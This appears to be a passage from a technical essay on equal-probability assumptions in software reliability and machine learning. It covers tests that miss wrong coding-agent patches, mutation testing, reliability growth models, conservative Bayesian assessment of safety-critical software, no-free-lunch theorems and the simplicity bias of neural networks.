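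Recent coding agents also do much better than those ratios would suggest, although they still make mistakes that tests miss. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. Of 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (about 20%) failed the stronger ones. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied three agents on the same benchmark and found that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fix. Some differences were harmless, and the paper estimated that about 11% of passing patches were wrong. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a much lower failure rate for contest problems whose tests are designed to catch wrong answers. Only 4 of 216 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests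 failed the contest site's full tests.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* against combining such figures into a general rate, because each depends on which patches researchers examined and how they judged them. The same tests would let through a different share of wrong patches if a different system had written the patches. This limits what we can conclude from the 20%, and it limits what we can conclude from a count of possible programs even more, because that count ignores who or what wrote the program.

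### Mutants and real faults

The Astroalign experiment gives every mutant the same weight, so its value as a measure of tests depends partly on how well mutants represent real mistakes. The usual justification is the coupling effect, which *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) describes as the assumption that tests able to detect simple faults are likely to detect complex ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites several studies of conventional software that support it. The coupling effect is a good reason to use mutants to find weak tests, but not to think that mutants are equally probable, because the same test can catch both a common mistake and one that nobody makes.

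Mutants may also be spread more evenly through a program than real faults, as *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) notes. Suppose a suite kills 440 of 463 mutants, or 95%, and the 23 survivors are all in the part of the program where programmers make half their mistakes. The suite could then miss far more than 5% of real faults.

Real faults can also be harder to notice than mutations. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve language models reviewed code for computer hardware. Some versions contained a real bug made by a language model, and others contained a mutation in the same design. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 mutations. This may be because a mutation such as a reversed comparison stands out, while a real bug is part of code that a model generated to look right. The experiment tested reviewers, so the gap could be different for automated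 tests.

Some faults have no corresponding mutant. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) found that existing mutation methods could reproduce only 20% of the faults in several collections of deep-learning bugs. The figure rose to 43% after excluding two collections that were largely outside the mutation tool's scope.

Fotinós and Cabral suggest using language models to generate mutants that differ more from the original program but still pass its tests. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) reports that mutants written by language models resemble real faults more closely than mutants made by fixed rules, but that more of them are duplicates and fewer compile. Such mutants could reveal gaps in a test suite that small edits miss. But a count of them would also depend on which mistakes the model tends to produce. If a model wrote the same mistake in twenty different ways,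 that mistake would count twenty times, even if programmers rarely made it.

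## Equal probabilities for faults and failure rates

A count of surviving mutants gives every possible mistake the same weight. Reliability engineers made a similar assumption about real faults in the early 1970s, when they began using a program's past failures to predict how often it would fail. They could check the assumption by observing when the next failure occurred.

### Equal faults

The Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972 is one of the earliest and best-known methods of this kind. It assumes that a program starts with N faults, that each causes failures at random at the same rate φ, and that programmers fix each fault perfectly as soon as it causes a failure. By the time of the i-th failure they have fixed i − 1 faults, so the program's failure rate is

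λᵢ = φ(N − i + 1).

A program with 20 faults, each of which causes one failure per 1,000 hours, fails every 50 hours on average. After ten fixes it fails every 100 hours. Each fix lowers the failure rate by the same amount, and each remaining fault is equally likely to cause the next failure. Engineers don't know the initial number of faults, N, or the failure rate per fault, φ, in advance, so they usually pick the values that make the recorded times between failures most probable.

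Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, tested the Jelinski-Moranda model on failure records collected by John Musa of Bell Labs. For one system, the estimate of N after each failure from the 25th to the 38th equalled the number of faults already fixed. This implied that no faults remained, but the program kept failing. In almost every data set they analysed, the model overestimated the program's reliability.

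Littlewood and Sofer also tried a Bayesian version, with uniform priors for φ and for the initial failure rate. It gave better predictions for every data set, but most were still too optimistic. They blamed the assumption, shared by both versions, that all faults contribute equally.

Assuming that all faults cause failures at the same rate makes a program look better than it is. Suppose a program has ten faults that each cause a failure every 100 hours, and 90 that each cause one every 100,000 hours. At first it fails about every 10 hours. Programmers tend to find the frequent faults first, and once they have fixed all ten, the program fails about every 1,100 hours. Someone who assumes equal rates sees that ten fixes have removed 99% of the failures and concludes that hardly any faults are left, when there are still 90.

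Real faults can differ even more than this. In 1984, E. N. Adams of IBM published an analysis of the bug histories of the company's mainframe operating systems. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that about a third of the faults he studied each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

Bev Littlewood had proposed a correction in 1980, in which each fault has its own rate. The rates come from a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to φ^(a−1)e^(−bφ) for some positive a and b. A fault with rate φ stays hidden for a time t with probability e^(−φt). Multiplying the two gives

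φ^(a−1)e^(−(b+t)φ),

which is another gamma distribution, with a mean of a/(b + t). If testing has revealed n faults by time t, the program's failure rate is therefore

λ(t) = a(N − n)/(b + t).

The longer a fault has stayed hidden, the lower its failure rate is likely to be, so later fixes tend to reduce the program's failure rate less than earlier ones. The estimated failure rate also falls while the program runs without failing, whereas in the Jelinski–Moranda model it falls only when someone fixes a fault.

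Barendregt and van Pul's *On the estimation of the parameters for the Littlewood model* (1995) treats the older model as a limiting case of Littlewood's. As a and b grow without limit while a/b stays fixed, the faults' failure rates converge to the same value. Littlewood's model fitted some real data better than other models, but Barendregt and van Pul consider its way of assigning rates rather ad hoc. The evidence against equal faults is stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement. According to *Good enough reliability models* (2024), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, there is too little reliability data to be confident that any of the proposed models consistently predicts best.

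### Debugging and thermodynamics

Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, also give each bug its own failure rate, but they use mathematics from statistical mechanics. A bug that makes a fraction E of all tests fail survives t random tests with a probability of about e^(−Et). They define the program's temperature as T = 1/t, so this probability becomes e^(−E/T), which has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution. The bug's failure rate corresponds to energy, and the program's temperature falls with more testing.

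The similarity doesn't depend on the equal a priori probability postulate. In a gas, the exponential follows from giving equal probability to all microstates of a larger system, whereas in software it follows from running independent tests that each have the same chance of triggering the bug. The survival probabilities also belong to separate bugs, so they need not add up to 1. The model therefore doesn't support treating programs, or the bugs in them, as equally probable.

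Its main result is that the failure rate of a large program falls roughly as k/t, for some constant k, although the chance that any one bug survives falls exponentially. This happens if the number of bugs with rates between ε and ε + dε is initially (k/ε)dε over a wide range. Each bug contributes ε to the failure rate if it survives, so the total is

E(t) = ∫ ε × (k/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = k ∫ e^(−εt) dε ≈ k/t.

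With this distribution, every tenfold range of rates contains the same number of bugs, about 2.3k. For example, as many bugs have rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 as between one in a million and one in ten million. Brady and colleagues find that Adams's data fit this pattern at low rates, but that the number of bugs changes more steeply at high rates. Adams's measurements thus show that the bugs are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale over part of the range, which no principle of indifference could have guaranteed.

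If the failure rate falls as k/t, doubling the average time between failures requires doubling the total test time. Progress can be even slower. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system for which, after 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70.

We can bound a program's expected failure rate without knowing how the rates of its faults vary. After a time t, a fault with rate ε contributes εe^(−εt) on average. This is greatest when ε = 1/t, where it equals 1/(2.718t), so N faults contribute at most N/(2.718t). If a program began with 100 faults and programmers fixed each one that appeared in 10,000 hours of testing, its expected failure rate is at most one failure per 272 hours. The worst case occurs when all the faults have the same rate of one failure per 10,000 hours. The Jelinski–Moranda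 model is too optimistic because it estimates the common rate from the faults that appeared first.

### No failures in 1,000 tests

Safety-critical software often passes all its tests, so there are no failures to fit a model to. Suppose the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor handles 1,000 test demands correctly. Let p be its probability of failing on any one demand, and assume that the demands are independent. The probability of 1,000 correct responses is (1 − p)^1000, and the estimate of p depends on the prior.

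After n tests without failure, two common priors for the failure probability p lead to posterior distributions proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1), which have a mean of a/(a + b). For a uniform prior, a = 1 and b = n + 1, so the mean is 1/(n + 2), or 1/1002 when n = 1000. Jeffreys's general rule, which gives equivalent priors whatever scale is used for p, leads here to a prior proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). Then a = 1/2 and b = n + 1/2, so the mean is 1/(2n + 2), or 1/2002 for the same n.

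A third choice is a prior uniform in the logarithm of p, from one in a billion up to 1. Its density is proportional to 1/p, so the mean after the tests is

∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ [(1 − p)ⁿ/p] dp.

The top integral is almost exactly 1/(n + 1). The bottom one is very close to

ln(10⁹) − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) = 20.72 − 7.49 ≈ 13.24,

because the integral of [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]/p from 0 to 1 equals the sum in brackets. The mean is therefore about 0.000999/13.24, or 0.000075.

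| Prior for p | Expected p after 1,000 tests | Probability that the next 1,000 demands all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.000998 | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 0.000500 | 71% |
| Uniform in the logarithm | 0.000075 | 95% |

The answers differ by a factor of 13 even though the evidence is the same, and the third also depends on the lower limit. Its mean would be 0.00016 with a limit of one in a million and 0.00005 with a limit of one in a trillion. A thousand tests can't help to choose between these limits, because a program with either failure probability would almost certainly pass them all.

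*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on assisted and automated driving, says that a Jeffreys prior contradicts the principle of indifference because it puts more weight near zero than a flat prior does. But as in the cube factory example, the principle doesn't determine which scale the prior should be flat on.

A uniform prior also does not describe what engineers believe about a reactor's shutdown software. Before any tests, it gives a probability of 1/2 that the software fails on more than half of all demands, and a probability of 99.9% that it fails on more than one in 1,000. Failure records from comparable systems would be a better basis for a prior, where they exist.

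### The worst prior that fits the stated beliefs

In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, instead of choosing a complete prior. They then consider every prior consistent with those beliefs and report the least favourable conclusion that any of these priors gives after the tests. The method uses a set of distributions, as supporters of imprecise probability recommend.

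Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, illustrate the need for it with the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B. Its main protection software was originally supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this, and after a review of the whole plant's safety, regulators accepted one in 1,000. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident of the 1 in 10,000 claim could treat the 1 in 1,000 claim as true.

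Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that p is at most one in 10,000 and is unwilling to say anything more. The worst prior that fits this belief puts 99% of the probability at exactly p = 0.0001 and the other 1% at p = 1. The expected failure probability is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101,

which is ten times worse than one in 1,000. To reach one in 1,000 without any tests, the assessor would have to be 99.91% confident of the stronger claim.

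Passing tests lowers this figure greatly. After 1,000 demands without failure, p can't be 1, and the worst case puts the remaining 1% of the probability at about p = 0.0011. A program much worse than that would probably have failed a test, and a much better one would add little to the expected failure probability. The worst-case expectation is now about 0.000104, lower than the results from the uniform and Jeffreys priors. The improvement depends on the assessor's initial confidence, and the figure would be 0.00038 if they had been only 50% confident that p was at most one in 10,000. The assessor therefore needs good evidence for the initial belief, such as experience with similar systems or independent checks of the code.

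A uniform prior on p, the probability of failure per demand, can be far from the worst case, even though its weight on high values of p can make it look cautious. Salako and Muhammad (2025) show this in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without failure are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 will succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of p: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the worst prior that agrees with these three probabilities, the same confidence requires 46,861 demands without failure.

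That prior puts nearly all its probability at about p = 0.00024, which is low enough that a system might pass the tests but high enough to make a failure in the next 46 demands a concern. The uniform prior spreads the same probability evenly up to p = 1, and the tests easily rule out most of that range. An assessor who can defend only the three probabilities therefore cannot justify stopping after 4,602 tests.

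The worst prior depends on the test results and the claim under assessment, so nobody could adopt it as a belief in advance. Salako and Muhammad say that it doesn't represent the assessor's actual beliefs, which consist only of the stated probabilities. If those beliefs are too weak, the results can seem extreme. For example, after a single failure, the worst-case probability of future success may be zero, however many successes follow. Salako and Muhammad defend this result as exposing an unfavourable possibility that the evidence hasn't ruled out.

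Several recent studies extend the method. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies it when one test's result may affect the probability of the next. Others apply it to decisions about how widely to deploy self-driving cars as evidence of their safety grows, or how much a program's record should count when assessing a new version.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers software that monitors a self-driving car and can override its decisions. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. An assessor is 90% confident that the monitor meets its accuracy target, and is certain only that its total failure probability is above some tiny minimum. The monitor then intervenes once when it shouldn't.

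The assessor's beliefs allow that a monitor good enough to meet the target might fail only by missing dangers. In that case, an unnecessary intervention would prove that the monitor wasn't good enough, so the worst-case confidence drops to zero and never recovers. But if the log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, enough successful operation will restore the assessor's confidence. Less detailed data thus produce a more favourable verdict, which Salako and Muhammad warn can be dangerously optimistic. If the assessor can justify a separate minimum for each type of failure, confidence can recover even when the log gives the details.

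### Equal chances by design

Testers can make inputs equally probable by choosing them with a random number generator. The equality then comes from how the inputs are drawn, and anyone can verify it by checking the generator.

Random draws support some conclusions without any prior over programs. If a program fails on one in 1,000 of the possible inputs, the probability that it passes 4,602 independent draws is 0.999^4602, or about 1%. A rule that accepts only programs that pass all 4,602 will therefore rarely accept a program that fails that often. But 99% credence that a particular program fails less often than that requires a prior. A uniform prior over failure rates happens to give the same 99% after the same number of tests.

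Both calculations also assume that every wrong answer is noticed during testing, and they apply only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose the cinema tests its age check with whole numbers from 0 to 99, each equally probable. The faulty program `age > 18` gives the wrong answer only at 18, so it fails on 1% of these inputs. If 4% of the cinema's customers are 18, it fails for 4% of customers, and if none are 18, it never fails.

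In general, a user's failure probability is the sum of the probabilities that the user enters each failing input. If no input is more than c times as common in use as in the tests, the failure probability in use is at most c times the failure probability in the tests. For the first cinema, c has to be at least 4. For many programs it would be enormous. Most numbers people type into an order form are below a million, but a uniform draw from all 64-bit whole numbers has less than one chance in ten trillion of being that small, so a test that used such draws could run for years without trying an ordinary order.

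Reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs in actual use the operational profile. If testers draw inputs from this profile, the failure rate in testing is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in use, even though the inputs aren't equally probable. Littlewood and Strigini report that engineers have done this in realistic industrial conditions and confirmed the predictions in later use. But they add that reliability can vary considerably between users, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another.

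Shape of Code's *deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) finds that papers on reliability models rarely mention whether the tests match what customers do. Brady and colleagues expect the mismatch to matter, because testing removes only the bugs that the tests trigger. In their experience, a second tester often quickly finds important bugs in software that someone else has already tested.

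### Maximum entropy with measured averages

Software engineers have also used MaxEnt with more information than a list of possibilities. *Learning Component Size Distributions for Software Cost Estimation* (Sharma, Pendharkar and Karmeshu, 2020) applies it to the number of lines in each component of a program. One of the paper's 30 datasets is a communication package with 781 components, the longest of which has 410 lines. Given only that maximum, MaxEnt would make every size from 1 to 410 equally probable, for an average of about 205 lines, whereas the actual average is 46.

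Sharma and colleagues added constraints on the averages, using the same method that gives unequal probabilities for Jaynes's die. They considered three cases:

- If we know the ordinary average size, MaxEnt gives an exponential distribution, in which each extra line reduces the probability by the same ratio.
- If we know the average of log(n + a), where n is the size and a is a constant, the probability of size n is proportional to (n + a)^(−β). For large components this is close to a power law, so very large components are less rare than in an exponential distribution.
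- If we know the averages of both n and log n, the result is a gamma distribution.

The second distribution was fitted to 28 of the datasets. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the predicted and observed cumulative distributions, found no significant mismatch in 27 of them. For the communication package, the fitted curve puts about 2.5% of components above 205 lines, whereas equal probabilities would put half there.

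The exception was a statistics package. An exponential distribution didn't fit it either, but a gamma distribution passed the test. For the two remaining datasets, in Ada and Fortran, both distributions passed, and the gamma fitted more closely.

These results are much better than a uniform distribution would give, but they don't show that MaxEnt can predict component sizes from an average alone, because Sharma and colleagues chose a and β to fit the whole observed distribution as closely as possible. The usual form of the test is too lenient when it compares a curve with the same data used to fit it. Some of the datasets are also tiny, with nine components in one and ten in another, so many different curves would have passed.

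The choice of constraints also depended on the data, since Sharma and colleagues tried the gamma distribution on the statistics package after the other two distributions had failed. They acknowledge that new data might require new constraints. Jaynes thought MaxEnt should work this way, treating each failure as a sign of missing information, but it means that the successful fits support the chosen averages more than the principle. A stricter test would fix the constraints in advance and predict the component sizes of programs that were not used to choose them.

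Wu, Yang and colleagues (2004), in *Application of maximum entropy principle to software failure prediction*, used MaxEnt to predict which inputs would make a program fail. One of their models relied on how often particular inputs and failures had occurred together, and the other on the relation between faults and the failures they cause. In 17 experiments on five programs, the two models had an average precision of 0.876 and 0.858. (Precision usually means the share of predicted failures that really happen.)

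## Uniform over source text, over functions or over weights

To estimate what a program does with an untested input, a person needs a prior over its possible behaviours, because an average length or failure count doesn't determine the answer. They could give equal probability to every function the program might compute, to every string of code it might consist of or, if it is a neural network, to every setting of its weights. These choices can lead to very different predictions from the same test results.

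### Every function equally probable

A function here is a complete list of outputs, one for each input. Two programs that give the same output for every input compute the same function, even if their source texts differ. A program that takes two bits, x and y, and returns one bit has four possible inputs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions it could compute.

Suppose a tester gives each function a probability of 1/16, then tries (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) and gets 0 each time. The two functions that remain are "always 0" and "and", which returns 1 only for (1,1). They are equally probable, so the fourth output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same holds whatever the first three outputs are, because exactly one function continues them with a 0 and one with a 1.

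If all functions are equally probable, a program's results on some inputs give no information about its results on the others, as with equal weights for all sequences of die throws. Suppose the cinema's age check accepts whole numbers from 0 to 99 and answers "yes" or "no", so that there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions. If a program gives the right answer at 90 of these ages, 1,024 functions remain and only one is correct, so the probability that the program is sound is less than 0.1%. But if the tester is sure that the program says "yes" at or above some threshold age and "no" below it, a "no" at 17 and a "yes" at 18 are enough to prove it sound.

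The philosopher Rudolf Carnap considered a prior of this kind in the 1940s. His "state-descriptions" specify which properties each individual has, much as a function specifies every output. Carnap rejected equal weights for state-descriptions because they make it impossible to learn from experience. He preferred to give equal weight to each possible number of individuals with a property, then divide that weight equally among the state-descriptions with that number. For the two-bit program, the number of 1s among the outputs ranges from 0 to 4, so each number gets 1/5. "Always 0" is the only function with no 1s, so it gets the whole 1/5, while "and" shares its 1/5 with three other functions and gets 1/20. After three zeros, the probability of a fourth is therefore 4/5.

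This prior permits learning, but it doesn't account for which inputs resemble each other. Suppose a tester has tried the cinema's program at every age except 5 and got the right answer each time, for a total of 82 yeses and 17 noes. Carnap's rule then gives a probability of 82% that the program would admit a five-year-old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* likens Carnap's measures to the credences of someone who hasn't yet learned anything, but most testers already know that age checks usually have a threshold.

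### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved theorems about machine learning that generalise the 50:50 result. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Any method of prediction makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three and three errors in one, because each pattern of right and wrong predictions occurs in exactly one history. We can construct that history by making each day's oatmeal agree or disagree with the prediction. If the eight histories are equally probable, every method has an expected error rate of 1/2.

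Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. If so, choosing the method that performed best on data set aside for checking is no more justified than choosing the one that performed worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that nobody has given a good reason to treat all histories as equally probable, and that doing so amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) makes the same objection with the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years. Under a uniform prior over possible sequences of daily colours, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

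A uniform prior over functions also implies that patterns are very rare. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) uses the fact that at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of n-bit strings have a complexity of n − k or less. At most one string in 512 can therefore be shortened by ten bits or more. Someone who considers all output lists equally probable should be almost certain that the actual list has hardly any pattern to exploit. How much the theorems matter in practice depends on whether real problems are like this, and people don't usually write software to compute patternless lists.

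Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that a method that uses only data needs some built-in bias to learn anything. But they point out that many standard methods also take a model as input, meaning a set of hypotheses someone has chosen for the problem. We can then justify a method by showing that it does well relative to that model. The assumption that an age check has a threshold is such a model, and the tester has to defend it with knowledge of how people write age checks.

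### Random bits fed to a computer

Giving equal probability to bits of code leads to a preference for simple functions. Suppose a computer reads its program one bit at a time, and a fair coin determines each bit. Each toss matches the corresponding bit of a particular program with probability 1/2, so a program of L bits has probability

(1/2) × (1/2) × … × (1/2) = 2^(−L).

The computer must be able to recognise the end of a program, so no program can be the beginning of another. This rule also ensures that the probabilities of all programs sum to no more than 1.

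Counting all strings of a fixed length gives the same weights, because the unread bits after a program act like the comments that pad out short source texts. The probability of an output is the sum of 2^(−L) over all programs that produce it. Ray Solomonoff proposed using such weights, now called the universal prior, for prediction in the 1960s.

A small invented language shows the effect on the two-bit functions. In this language, the program `0` means "always 0", `10` means "always 1", and `11` means that the next four bits list the four outputs. "Always 0" then has a probability of 1/2 from its short program and 1/64 from its list, or 33/64 in total. "And" can be written only as a list, so its probability is 1/64. After three zeros, the probability that the fourth output is 0 is 33/34, or about 97%.

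But if the designer of the language had used `0` for "and", the probability that the fourth output is 1 would be 33/34. On a sufficiently general computer, called a universal machine, any program in another language has an equivalent that is longer by at most a fixed number of bits, c, because a fixed-length translator can do the conversion. An output's probabilities in the two languages therefore differ by a factor of at most about 2^c. This factor matters little when two outputs differ in complexity by thousands of bits, but c can easily be larger than the difference in complexity between "and" and "always 0".

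Baez and Stay (2010), in *Algorithmic Thermodynamics*, treat these programs as the microstates of statistical mechanics. They consider every program that eventually halts and prints a whole number. There are infinitely many, so no uniform distribution exists: if each had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite, and if each had zero, the total would be zero. Fotinós and Cabral avoid the problem by setting a maximum length. Baez and Stay instead apply MaxEnt with a known average length, which gives

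p(x) = e^(−γ|x|)/Z,

where |x| is the length of program x, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the Boltzmann distribution with length in place of energy. If γ = ln 2, each extra bit halves the probability, as with the coin. (No finite average length leads to exactly this value on a universal machine, so the coin's weights are a limiting case.)

An output's algorithmic entropy is the negative base-2 logarithm of its total weight. Leonid Levin proved that this differs from the output's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant that depends on the programming language. A short program can print the first 2,000 bits of 1/3, which alternate between 0 and 1, so that string has low algorithmic entropy. The shortest program for a string without any pattern has to contain the string itself.

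Baez and Stay also add constraints on the average output and the average logarithm of the running time, and obtain an "algorithmic temperature" and an "algorithmic pressure" that obey the same equation as their physical counterparts. They acknowledge that they chose the correspondences somewhat arbitrarily and that the significance of the idea "remains a bit mysterious". MaxEnt favours short programs here only because length is one of the constraints, and nobody has measured the programs' average length. The physical argument from ergodicity doesn't justify favouring them either. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023) notes that computers depend on memory states staying as they are, so a physicist must treat each memory state separately, even at the same temperature and pressure.

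### A single neuron

The behaviour of a neural network depends on a large number of adjustable values called weights. The simplest case is a single neuron that outputs 1 when

w₁x + w₂y + b > 0,

and 0 otherwise. Suppose w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, which makes 27 settings. When b is −1, the sum exceeds 0 only if both inputs and both weights are 1, so eight of the nine settings compute "always 0" and the other computes "and". When b is 0, the four settings without a positive weight also compute "always 0". When b is 1, the output for (0,0) is 1. "Always 0" therefore has 12 settings in total.

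| Function | Settings |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| "And", "or" and nine others | 1 each |
| Exclusive-or, its opposite, and "not both" | 0 |

Exclusive-or returns 1 when exactly one input is 1, and no weights of any size can produce it. It would require w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be above 0, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, would have to be above 0 too. But b and w₁ + w₂ + b would have to be 0 or less, so the same sum would also have to be 0 or less. ("Not both" is missing only because the permitted values are so few. The weights −2 and −2 with b = 3 would compute it.)

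If all 27 settings are equally probable, three zeros leave 12 settings for "always 0" and one for "and". The fourth output is then 0 with probability 12/13, or about 92%. If each parameter could instead be any number from −1 to 1, with equal probability for equal volumes, the probability would be 13/14, or about 93%.

The priors also give different probabilities for other results. The table shows the probability that the output for (1,1) is 0, given the outputs for (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0).

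| What is equally probable | After 0, 0, 0 | After 0, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Numbers of 1s, then functions with that number (Carnap) | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| Bits of code in the invented language | 33/34 | 1/2 |
| Settings of the neuron | 12/13 | 0 |

In the last column, a fourth output of 0 would make the function exclusive-or, and a 1 would make it "or". The neuron can compute "or" but not exclusive-or, so someone who used a uniform prior over its settings would be certain of a 1. That is correct if the program is a single neuron, but may be badly wrong otherwise. As with Bertrand's chords, we have to know how someone produced the program before we can choose between these answers.

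### What random weights compute

In larger networks, too, some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. There are 128 input combinations and therefore 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, almost all of which the network can compute. They set the weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded how often each function appeared.

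Some functions appeared very often in the ten billion draws. If all functions had been equally probable, the chance of seeing any function twice would have been less than one in 10¹⁸. The frequencies fitted a law in which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one appears in about 1% of draws. Extrapolating the law to all the functions gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws are too few to measure how rare the rarest functions are.

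The common functions were all simple. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a compression method to estimate the complexity, K, of each list of outputs. They compared the results with a bound from earlier work,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants that depend on the system. Under this bound, no complex function can be common, though a simple one may be rare. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists other systems with the same tendency, including models of RNA, protein structures and financial markets.

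Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether this preference for simple functions explains why networks make good predictions. They again used seven binary inputs, this time with a ten-layer network whose preference they could weaken by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. For comparison, a learner that picks at random from all 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the first 64 outputs did no better than chance on the rest, as the no-free-lunch argument implies. Anyone who argues from the number of possible functions, whether about software faults or about the goals of AI systems, needs a reason to think the real process isn't similarly skewed towards some of them.

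Networks with a strong bias towards simplicity did much better than those with a weaker one when the function they had to learn was simple, but both did poorly when it was very complex. Even the weaker bias gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 are together about 1,000 times as probable as those of complexity 50. A network can therefore give each simple function a much higher probability than each complex one and still usually produce a complex one.

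Mingard and colleagues also found that widening the range of starting weights increased errors on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Those networks were too large for the full calculation, so the evidence for the same mechanism there is less direct. They also accept that training adds useful biases of its own, and suggest that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from such biases.

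### How far training departs from random sampling

An untrained network's weights can literally follow a uniform or bell-shaped distribution, because engineers usually set the starting weights with a random number generator. Training by gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the network's errors on its training examples. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent samples "close to uniformly" from the weight settings that fit the examples, which resembles applying the postulate of equal a priori probabilities to training.

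In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues examined the assumption by training between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on the same task, each from different starting weights. They counted how often training produced each function and compared this with an estimate of how often random weights that fit the training examples would produce it. The two probabilities were strongly correlated for several kinds of network and data. But the estimate relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and there were still smaller differences that depended on the details of training.

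A more direct method is to draw random weights until a network makes no mistakes on the training examples. Chiang and colleagues did this in 2022 and reported that such networks predicted about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the match to the starting weights used for training. With 16 training images of handwritten zeros and sevens, the random networks classified 82.8% of new images correctly. Trained networks scored 83.6% with the 2022 starting weights, but 96.3% with standard ones. The 2022 weights were so large that training had little effect once a network classified all 16 images correctly. The size of the weights didn't affect the random networks' accuracy, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change how these networks classify images.

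Random drawing is practical only for tiny tasks, because the chance of fitting every example falls rapidly as examples are added. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, avoided this problem by using the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists use to estimate how many microstates a system has at each energy. They restricted each weight to −1 or 1, so their smallest network, with 75,958 weights, has 2^75,958 settings. Each setting is a microstate, and its scores on the training images and on new images define its macrostate. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and favours moves to macrostates it has visited less often. It estimates the relative number of settings in each macrostate from the correction needed to visit them all equally often.

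Nearly all the settings that classified every training image correctly had about the same accuracy on new images. The table compares this typical accuracy with that of gradient descent for the smallest network. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing images. Guessing would be right 10% of the time in both collections.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
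|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

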